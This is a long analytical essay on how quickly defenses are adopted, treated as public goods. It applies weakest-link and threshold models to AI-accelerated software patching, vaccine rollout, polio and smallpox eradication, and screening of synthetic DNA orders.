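Some expect AI to speed up defenders' work as well. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how defenders could use AI to work faster and at larger scale, for example in hardening their systems. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) suggest in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that organizations may create and install their own patches without the software maker's approval. That would remove one source of delay, but they note questions about whether the patches would work and who would be liable if they didn't. They call their ideas speculation.

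Kapoor and colleagues describe a stronger version of this optimism, which they say many AI chief executives share. On this view, superintelligent AI will remove the obstacles that slow organizations and regulators, so adoption could speed up as much as invention.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't consider such delays permanent and want to know whether simulated testing and changes to regulatory institutions could shorten them, so in their view the value of *a* depends partly on reform.

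*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they cite for this view, also rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI progress suddenly becomes explosive. If that is right, s will be smaller too, and defenses will lose less of their lead.

One slow step can keep the speedup factor *a* low even if AI greatly speeds up the others. Suppose adoption takes eight years, with three for manufacturing, three for approval and two for installation. If AI makes manufacturing ten times as fast and changes nothing else, adoption still takes 5.3 years, and *a* is only 1.5. Instant manufacturing would raise *a* to just 1.6.

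Reports from companies suggest that organizations change slowly. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have not worked out what to do after giving their workers AI tools. Mollick hears from executives that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but that this has caused infighting and strain instead of a company-wide boom. These are executives' impressions of productivity, not defense. Still, a weakest-link defense needs the whole organization to finish, so a few fast teams may not be enough.

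Defenders also have less freedom than attackers to let AI act by itself. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that attackers can clearly tell when an attack works and lose little when it fails. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked, and a mistake can shut down the system they are protecting, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. If Chismon is right, AI will speed up attackers' deployment more than defenders' adoption, at least for now.

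In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, distinguishes the next few years from the long run. He thinks AI may eventually check every line of code and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, but warns that it is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity.

Others also expect a dangerous transition. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. In March 2026, security leaders warned in Otto's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, cites the precedent of hacking tools such as Metasploit, which caused alarm in the 2000s but which serious defenders began using to test their own systems.

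The formula produces this pattern if invention speeds up before adoption does. The weakest-link defense with a ten-year lead has a margin of +2. If invention becomes ten times as fast while adoption only doubles in speed, the margin falls to −3. If adoption later reaches 16 times its original speed, the margin rises to +0.5. Lahav and the optimists could therefore agree about AI's long-run effects and still disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be.

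### Measurements that could settle the dispute

To estimate *a*, researchers could compare similar defenses from before and after AI tools became common. For each defense, they would record how long half, 90% and all of the necessary actors took to adopt it. The number of people who use AI is a poor substitute for these adoption times, because a hospital or ministry can buy an AI tool long before it finishes installing a defense.

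Average adoption times could also be misleading. Suppose 189 countries cut their adoption time from 4 years to about five months, while one still needs 8 years. The average falls by almost 90%, but under the weakest-link model the group still waits 8 years. This concern may be realistic. *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organizations that can use AI for defense and those that cannot.

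Estimating s would require a separate record for each field of when dangerous inventions and the defenses against them appear. Proofs in mathematics are a poor guide to vaccines, because a proof needs no trials or factories. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing AI agents on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research. These tests should show whether AI is taking over more of the work that invention requires.

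Deciding between Kapoor and colleagues' view and Lahav's would take repeated measurements, because both expect defenders to lag at first. If s/a rises and stays high, organizations are still holding defenses back. If it rises and later falls, the danger was temporary, as Lahav expects. If it stays close to 1, adoption is keeping pace with invention, as the optimists hope.

Figures on attacks would be harder to interpret. The record number of patches without a matching rise in attacks could mean that defenders are keeping up, or that attackers have not yet used everything AI can find. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring D as the time from the discovery of a flaw to its first use in an attack. If that time is already short for most serious flaws and attacks still do not increase, slow deployment by attackers is unlikely to be the reason.

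## Software: finding flaws, writing fixes and installing them

People are safe from a software flaw only after someone finds it, someone writes a fix, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster, so software is an early test of whether writing and installing patches can keep up.

### Which rule each step follows

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, went through all three steps in 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers had noticed the underlying bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security startup Calif showed, with help from AI, that attackers could exploit them. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif told the PHP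 Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation published a fix on October 21.

Finding and fixing flaws are close to best shot by the four-question test. One team's discovery was enough to warn everyone, and one foundation's patch served every affected site, but each operator had to install it. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on the day of the fix. Taking a site offline protects it until it is patched, but nobody can use it in the meantime. Whittaker judges that the world largely avoided a wave of mass break-ins.

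| Step | If one actor does nothing | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | No change if someone else finds it | Best shot |
| Writing the fix | No change if another capable maintainer writes it | Best shot, with few possible suppliers |
| Installing it, where a breach spreads | Everyone connected is in danger | Weakest link |
| Installing it, where a breach stays put | Only that operator is in danger | Weakest target |

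The first two rows apply to a single flaw, but most software contains parts written by other people. A website built on 50 open-source components, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, needs 50 sets of maintainers to fix the flaws in their components. For the website's owner, writing fixes is therefore also a weakest-link step.

### When one unpatched computer endangers the others

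Installing fixes is a weakest-link good when a break-in at one place gives access to others. An intruder who gets into one unpatched computer in an office may be able to reach the payroll system through connections the office needs for its work. Suppliers create the same problem between firms. A company that looks after the computers of 200 clinics needs access to all of them, so an unpatched server at the company endangers all 200, however careful the clinics are. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* (2026), Verizon's annual study found that breaches involving suppliers and other third parties had risen by 60% and made up nearly half of the total.

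Self-spreading malware follows the threshold rule, but its threshold can be so high that defense against it is almost a weakest-link good. An infected computer can try to infect thousands of others in a short time, whereas a person with an infectious disease meets a limited number of people. If each infected computer would infect 1,000 others when none had the fix, the herd immunity formula, 1 − 1/R₀, implies that 99.9% of computers need the fix before the outbreak shrinks.

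Many breaches harm only the firm that neglected its patches, as when a shop loses its own sales records, and installation then fits the weakest-target model. A more careful neighbor gains only if attackers must choose between the two. The AI agents that attacked print-management servers in August 2026 compromised 395 organizations, so being slightly more careful than another firm offered little protection. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that analysts at the ratings agency Moody's think AI could make smaller firms worth attacking by lowering the cost of each attack. If attacks become cheap enough to hit every firm that has a flaw, a firm's safety will depend on its own patching and not on how it compares with its neighbors.

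### The 59 days before WannaCry

Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows on March 14, 2017. On May 12, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files and demanded payment, began using that flaw to infect computers around the world. The two best-shot steps, finding the flaw and writing the fix, were finished 59 days before the attack. An operator who took 30 days to install the patch had a protection margin of 29 days, while one who took 90 days was exposed to WannaCry for 31 days.

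The patch protected the computers that had it, but the outbreak could still disrupt their owners' work. Some English hospitals that escaped infection cut their connections as a precaution, and others relied on services that were down. Some operators patched late without being careless, because Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP, an older version, and did not release a public fix for it until May 13.

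The outbreak slowed within hours because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. This was a best-shot defense, and a lucky one, since nobody could have counted on the attackers leaving a switch.

### How many flaws AI has found, and how many people have fixed

The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, which has scanned widely used open-source software with its models. The table combines figures from Anthropic's dashboard and public ledger, as given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

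| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh on the maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. Of the flaws marked as disclosed, 4% had a fix.

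The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher. Anthropic has acknowledged that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company, twice the number in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count, but it still includes only 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or 12%. By VulnCheck's count, total findings grew by 11,813 between September 8 and November 2, while fixes grew by 15.

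People are the bottleneck at both later stages. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up.

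This moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The outside reviewers, by contrast, confirmed 94% of what they checked. One project is too few to show which figure is typical, but a volunteer who reads 19 false alarms has less time to write patches. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, describes bug-reporting programs that closed because they could not handle the volume of reports.

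### What early access achieved

Project Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organizations.

The head start sped up the search for flaws. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious ones, and several partners told the company they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

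Organizations that fixed their own code moved much faster than volunteers. Business customers using a different, publicly available Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their owning the code. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with the 629 confirmed patches in other people's projects. Anthropic's own issues may have been easier to fix, but the gap is what the public-goods model predicts when one organization controls every step.

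A head start is also temporary. The Moody's report cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber abilities. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained access to a comparable model between August and November 2026, when most of the disclosed open-source flaws were still unfixed.

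Critics doubt that the flaws mattered much. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 it traced to Anthropic. At the rate for all flaws published in 2026, they would have used about six, but the lower number could mean either that the flaws were unimportant or that users installed the patches in time. The security expert Bruce Schneier also objects that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to check its results, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

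### How long installation takes

The evidence on installation comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in security. Verizon, which sells security services, covered more than 13,000 organizations in its 2026 study, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the main results. Moody's used data from Bitsight, which rates companies' security. Qualys sells automated patching and supplied data to Verizon. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents Qualys's figures. In the table, "exploited flaws" are those that attackers are known to have used, based mainly on the list kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

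| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Verizon: median time to patch an exploited flaw fully | 43 days, up from 32 |
| Verizon: share of exploited flaws that organizations patched fully | 26%, down from 38% |
| Moody's: median time to patch an exploited flaw | 87 days |
| Moody's: median time to patch other flaws | 107 days |
| Qualys: copies of exploited flaws still open 28 days after listing | 35%, up from 27% |
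| Qualys: copies with no prospect of a fix soon | 9% |

An operator who matched Verizon's figure of 43 days would have finished installing the fix 16 days before WannaCry, while one who matched Moody's figure of 87 days would have finished 28 days after it.

Qualys also reports a much shorter median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it. One reason may be that Qualys counts each copy of a flaw separately, while Verizon's 43 days run until an organization has fully patched the flaw, which depends on its slowest computer. Under the exponential model, if each copy takes a median of 9 days to fix, a firm with 19 copies would take a median of 43 days to fix them all. The two measures may differ in other ways, but a gap of this size can arise without unusual neglect.

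Patching got worse in 2025, even though Qualys reports that organizations closed more flaws than ever. The number of copies of exploited flaws rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. In that time, the share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35%, but the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Alex Pinto, lead author on Verizon's study, as concluding that telling people to patch faster no longer makes sense at such volumes.

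Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from another vendor, the security company Detectify, on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old. These figures make firms look slower at fixing flaws than they are, because flaws that are fixed quickly rarely appear in a snapshot of open flaws. If firms fixed nine flaws in ten within 10 days and left the tenth open for 1,000 days, more than 80% of the open flaws on any given day would still be over 90 days old.

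None of the figures in the table can show how AI has changed installation times, because they all predate the start of Glasswing. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Moody's data date from February 2026.

How much these delays matter depends on how soon attacks start, and estimates of that vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers used serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026), a count by a small consultancy, gives a median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue.

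The 272 days probably overstate the time operators have. CISA started the catalogue only in 2021 and added many older flaws to it, and an attack can happen well before anyone confirms it. Heaton's breakdown also shows that confirmation came within 30 days of publication for 30% of the flaws but took more than a year for 47%. An operator who needs 87 days is too late for the first group and early for the second, but may not know which group a new flaw belongs to.

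### Whether faster discovery helps defenders

Experts quoted in the press disagree about whether AI helps defenders or attackers more. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for a venture capital firm, calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Justin Cappos of New York University thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them, as quoted in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The article also cites a Google report that criminals use AI to study published patches and identify the flaws in unpatched software.

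A patch can therefore alert attackers to a flaw at the same time as it lets defenders start fixing it. The illustrative table below shows how many days an operator is exposed if it takes 43 days to install a patch. Attackers either know about the flaw from the beginning, or learn of it from the patch and need three days to use it.

| How attackers learn of the flaw | Finding and fixing take 60 days | Finding and fixing take 6 days | Installation also falls to 4 days |
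|---|---|---|---|
| They know from the start | 103 | 49 | 10 |
| They learn from the patch | 40 | 40 | 1 |

Faster discovery and repair cut the exposure by more than half if attackers already know about the flaw. If they learn of it from the patch, only faster installation reduces the exposure.

Keeping an obscure flaw quiet is ceasing to be an option, even where leaving it alone might seem sensible. Of about 100,000 flaws published in 2026, attackers had used 1,363 by mid-November, according to the security company VulnCheck's figures in The Straits Times, and every unnecessary patch takes staff time away from other patches. But when one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027 the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before making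 it public, and 45 days for others, instead of 90. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with others finding the same bugs. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and VulnCheck blames the delay, which gives other people time to find and fix the flaws first.

AI thus helps defenders most with flaws that attackers would soon have found anyway, and the number of such flaws is growing. How much it helps still depends on installing the fixes, which AI has so far sped up less than finding flaws or writing fixes.

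### The cost of hurrying

Faster installation has its own risks. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a string of outages in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had kept some systems from restarting properly, including at the NSA. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

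Security experts and US officials quoted in a Reuters story in The Straits Times thought rushed patching was probably a major factor overall. Emergency patches can go into central systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, by Qualys's count, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

An operator that waits to test a patch may be acting sensibly for itself, but in the weakest-link model even careful operators can patch too slowly for the group. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and ten days of testing would remove that risk. If there is a 1% chance of an attack during those ten days, and an attack would cost the operator $1 million, waiting costs it $10,000 on average and saves it $20,000. But if the attack would also cost its customers $4 million, waiting costs the operator and its customers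 a combined $50,000 on average, and the operator should install the patch at once.

### Letting machines install the patches

Optimists answer that installation doesn't have to stay slow. Phones and browsers already update themselves, so the software maker installs fixes instead of leaving that to users, though one faulty update can then reach all of them. Abbasi argues for systems that confirm a flaw is present and then fix it without waiting for a person. Qualys sells such a system, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If approvals and scheduled maintenance account for most of the 43 days, removing them would shorten the wait far more than finding flaws faster would.

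How much this helps depends on the machines that automation cannot reach. Anthropic's new policy allows longer deadlines where patches are difficult to install, as in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a shared technical standard. If automatic patching covered 91% of computers within a day and left Qualys's 9% unpatched, it would protect most owners from breaches that do not spread. It would not stop the self-spreading program in the earlier example, since that required 99.9% coverage, or protect an office where attackers could get in through one of the unpatched computers. Pinto therefore recommends that organizations concentrate on limiting what attackers can reach.

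## Biology: vaccines, disease eradication and DNA synthesis screening

A vaccine must be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone, whereas a software patch can reach a computer seconds after its maker publishes it. Even after vaccination begins, the disease may survive for decades. How long people wait depends on whether they want to protect themselves, stop an outbreak or eradicate the disease.

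### How long vaccines have taken

On January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, the American company Moderna finalized the design of its vaccine. US regulators authorized it on December 18, 340 days later. Britain had authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on December 2, the first authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine anywhere based on results from a large trial.

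An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all the remaining time, which fits the prediction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that slow experiments will hold back drug development. AI could save months only by shortening those later steps.

After authorization, how long people waited for a vaccine depended on where they lived. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. The share in low-income countries took until 2023 to reach about one in three. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and by the time doses were plentiful, many clinics in low-income countries lacked staff and many people there no longer thought they needed a vaccine.

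Older vaccines have taken far longer to eradicate diseases. Edward Jenner tested the smallpox vaccine in 1796. The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) certified the disease's eradication in 1980.

Polio has had a vaccine since 1955, but the wild virus still paralyzes children. Afghanistan had reported 50 cases in 2026 by early November (Herriman 2026, *Polio*), and Pakistan had reported 11 by December 1 (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*). Their total of 61 already exceeds the 52 cases that Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* gives for all of 2025.

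| Disease | Vaccine | Later milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Designed January 2020 | First authorization, December 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | Designed January 2020 | One dose for a third of people in low-income countries, 2023 | About 3 years |
| Smallpox | 1796 | Last natural case, 1977 | 181 years |
| Polio | 1955 | Wild virus still spreading, 2026 | 71 years so far |

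For most of the 181 years between the first smallpox vaccine and the last natural case, governments made no joint effort to eradicate the disease. They first agreed to attempt it in 1959, and the WHO began its main campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

### Personal immunity, herd immunity and eradication

A vaccine can provide three kinds of protection, and each follows a different rule. A child who gets a measles vaccine gains personal immunity, a private benefit that doesn't depend on what other people do. Herd immunity follows the threshold rule, since an outbreak shrinks once enough people are immune. Eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because the disease has to disappear from every country.

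Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, quote the definition of eradication behind the 1980 announcement that smallpox had been eradicated. The definition required a permanent end to infections worldwide, after which "intervention measures are no longer needed." Countries could then stop vaccinating against smallpox. A country that eliminates a disease only within its own borders has to keep vaccinating in case a traveler brings it back.

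COVID-19 vaccines mostly protected the people who received them. They greatly reduced the risk of severe illness, but their protection against infection faded and new variants partly evaded it, so vaccination did not end the spread. The slow rollout in low-income countries therefore mostly harmed people in those countries. A slow smallpox program also imposed costs on other countries, because even a country with no cases had to keep paying for vaccination until the last country eliminated the disease.

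### Why the last country decides

The economist Scott Barrett has analyzed eradication as a public good. In Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, a disease disappears from a country once the vaccinated share p reaches the herd immunity threshold, and from the world once every country has reached it. For N countries, the condition is

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀

Barrett puts R₀ at about 6 for polio, which gives a vaccination threshold of 83%. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as large, so the threshold can exceed 92%. If 189 countries of equal size vaccinated 95% of their people against polio and one vaccinated 80%, average coverage would be almost 95%, but the virus would survive in the country at 80% and could return to any other whose coverage fell below the threshold.

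People mostly meet others nearby, so the weakest link may be a single district. Nine of Pakistan's 11 polio cases in 2026 were in one province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Barrett acknowledges that only the average vaccination rate would matter if everyone in the world mixed at random.

Voluntary vaccination tends to stop short of the coverage needed for eradication. Suppose people consider catching a disease 100 times as bad as getting vaccinated, counting the vaccine's cost and side effects. They will want the vaccine only while their chance of infection is above 1%. As coverage rises, that chance falls toward zero, so people lose interest while the disease is still circulating. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* notes that, in principle, this applies even to a disease as deadly as smallpox.

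Governments can subsidize or require vaccination, but each government also weighs its own costs and benefits. Barrett (2004) distinguishes four cases in *Eradication versus control*.

| Costs and benefits | Likely result if each government acts alone |
|---|---|
| Eradication would cost the world more than it is worth | Countries control the disease but do not eradicate it |
| Every country gains by eliminating the disease, whatever others do | Eradication |
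| Each country gains by eliminating it only if all the others do | Eradication or continued control, depending on what each expects of the others |
| The last country would lose by eliminating it, although the world would gain | Eradication fails |

In the third case, countries face the same problem as the students in the weakest-link experiments, and a credible assurance that everyone will take part may be enough. In the fourth, such an assurance doesn't help, because the last country would bear the cost of finishing eradication while most of the benefit would go to others. Success elsewhere can even weaken that country's motive, because fewer infections then arrive from abroad.

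Suppose eliminating a disease would cost the last country with the disease $100 million and save that country $2 million a year. At an interest rate of 3%, those savings are worth about $67 million today, so the country would lose about $33 million. If each of 189 other countries would save $1 million a year by ending vaccination, their combined savings are worth $6.3 billion today. Those countries could cover the last country's loss with about half a percent of their gain.

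### Why rich countries gain from paying

Smallpox eradication had a much higher return than this example. Barrett puts international spending on the campaign at about $100 million and the world's savings at $1.35 billion a year. At 3% interest, the savings were worth about 450 times the spending.

The benefit-cost ratio depends on which costs are included. Barrett's figure of 450 to 1 includes only the extra cost of eradicating smallpox over controlling it, so it leaves out developing countries' own spending. International donors paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from those countries, and including the rest would reduce the ratio to about 150 to 1. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett gives a ratio of about 90 to 1. Smallpox eradication was an exceptional investment by all three figures.

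Smallpox eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, mainly because it no longer had to vaccinate. The country would have gained about 50 times its outlay even if it had paid the whole international cost itself. India gained a similar amount, mostly from avoided illness, at an extra cost of about $17 million. India had therefore wanted to eliminate smallpox anyway, but its earlier attempts failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skill.

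Rich countries had less to gain from helping to control measles. Once a country has eliminated measles at home, a drop in cases abroad saves it little, because it must keep vaccinating until the disease is gone everywhere. Barrett therefore regards paying for measles control in poor countries as aid and paying for eradication as an investment.

Even with these incentives, the smallpox campaign nearly ran out of money. In its first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett suggests that governments hoped others would pay, or thought it fair to share the cost. The savings were also spread so thinly within each country that no group had much reason to lobby for them. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that success was not inevitable, although in theory free riding should not have been a problem.

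### Why smallpox ended and polio has not

In 1988, governments resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The wild virus was then endemic, or constantly present, in 125 countries and paralyzed more than 350,000 people a year, according to *Sailing in uncharted waters* (2016). By 2000 it was still endemic in 20 countries.

Under the exponential model, clearing 105 of 125 countries in 12 years implies that countries took about 6.5 years each on average, which puts the expected date for the last country around 2023 or 2024. The campaign could therefore go well for 12 years and look close to finished when it was only a third of the way through its expected duration. This calculation is illustrative and treats all countries alike.

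Smallpox was easier to eradicate than polio because almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find the cases and vaccinate the people around them without reaching the whole population. Patients were also usually too ill to move around much once they became infectious. Polio paralyzes only about one in 200 of the people it infects, so the 61 cases reported in 2026 suggest about 12,000 infections, nearly all of them detectable only by laboratory tests.

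The polio vaccine used in most campaigns contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few people are immune and sometimes regains the ability to paralyze. Barrett's case for eradicating polio assumes that countries can stop using this vaccine once the wild virus is gone. He cites estimates that the world would save $1.5 billion a year and the United States $230 million. If governments kept vaccinating as a precaution, the savings would be smaller.

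The two remaining countries also reinfect each other. Afghan officials attribute their outbreak to refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), while Herriman reports that the virus in three Pakistani cases was genetically linked to Afghanistan. If one country stopped transmission, it would still have to vaccinate heavily until the other did too. Both held vaccination campaigns at the same time in November, and a December campaign is meant to reach more than 45 million Pakistani children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026).

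Money cannot remove every obstacle. Gunmen have killed vaccinators in Pakistan, and the Taliban have restricted door-to-door vaccination in Afghanistan. In the early 2000s, about half of the world's polio cases were in Nigeria. According to Books & Ideas, the WHO raised the number of national vaccination days there from 5 in 2001 to 11 in 2003, but local resistance emerged that year. In 2004 Barrett thought eradication might succeed or fail in the Nigerian state of Kano. Nigeria has since stopped the wild virus, so even an expert could not predict which place would be the last to stop it.

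Smallpox eradication could also have stalled. In Ethiopia, one of the last countries to have the disease, famine was a far bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox in circulation, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. The difference between the two campaigns is therefore partly luck, although health workers have more chances to recover from setbacks when they can see the disease.

*Challenges to global measles eradication* reports that the polio eradication campaign's missed deadlines and cost overruns have discouraged donors from backing a measles campaign, even though measles is in some respects an easier target. Its infections are nearly always visible, for example, and its vaccine does not cause outbreaks.

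### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Eradication removes a disease from nature, but laboratories can now build genetic material from scratch. Biologists send a DNA sequence to a company, called a provider, which makes the molecule and ships it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists synthesized poliovirus. Providers began screening orders voluntarily a few years later.

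A provider that screens orders uses software to compare them with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The provider also verifies the customer's identity and legitimate need for the material. If an order raises concern, staff can ask questions, refuse it or report it. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from ASPR in the US health department, extends the customer check to people who receive such DNA from the buyer and recommends that everyone involved keep records.

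A provider that skips these checks makes other providers' checks less effective, because a customer they turn away can order from it instead. If a pandemic followed, the careful companies and their customers would suffer too. These answers to the four questions suggest that the weakest-link rule applies.

In practice, screening is closer to a weaker-link good. Each additional company that screens leaves fewer places to buy DNA without a check, and a report from one company could alert the police before the customer finds another. The benefit of partial screening depends on what attackers know. If 80% of companies screen, an attacker who chooses one at random has an 80% chance of facing a check, while one who knows which companies do not screen can avoid checks entirely.

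In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that by 2030, policies and disclosures will leave enough uncertainty that attackers cannot easily identify lax companies. They also want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those passed the tests, an attacker who chose a company at random would face effective screening 72% of the time.

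The most common estimate of current screening coverage comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders and customers. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Because the estimate measures capacity, it gives little indication of how many small companies screen. It also leaves out benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

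Competition discourages screening. A provider pays the full cost of its checks but receives only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing a pandemic, and a rival that skips the checks can charge less. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that major American companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. Their support fits the weakest-link rule, since a company may be willing to pay for screening as long as its competitors have to pay too.

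### What governments require

The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5, 2026. When it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarizes what suppliers must do to qualify:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA
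- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Certified benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework. Guidance from the Center for Health Security (2025) explains that the earlier framework let providers choose or write their own screening software. Under the new rules, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the software and the providers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

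But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them does not have to screen and has little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. In June, researchers and former officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Rules in Europe are also incomplete. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory for companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, recommends screening but does not require it.

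Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without any treaty, to keep their access to American customers. This incentive would get exporters to screen much sooner than negotiation could, but it gives a company that sells only in its home market no reason to do so.

### A fix that every provider had to install

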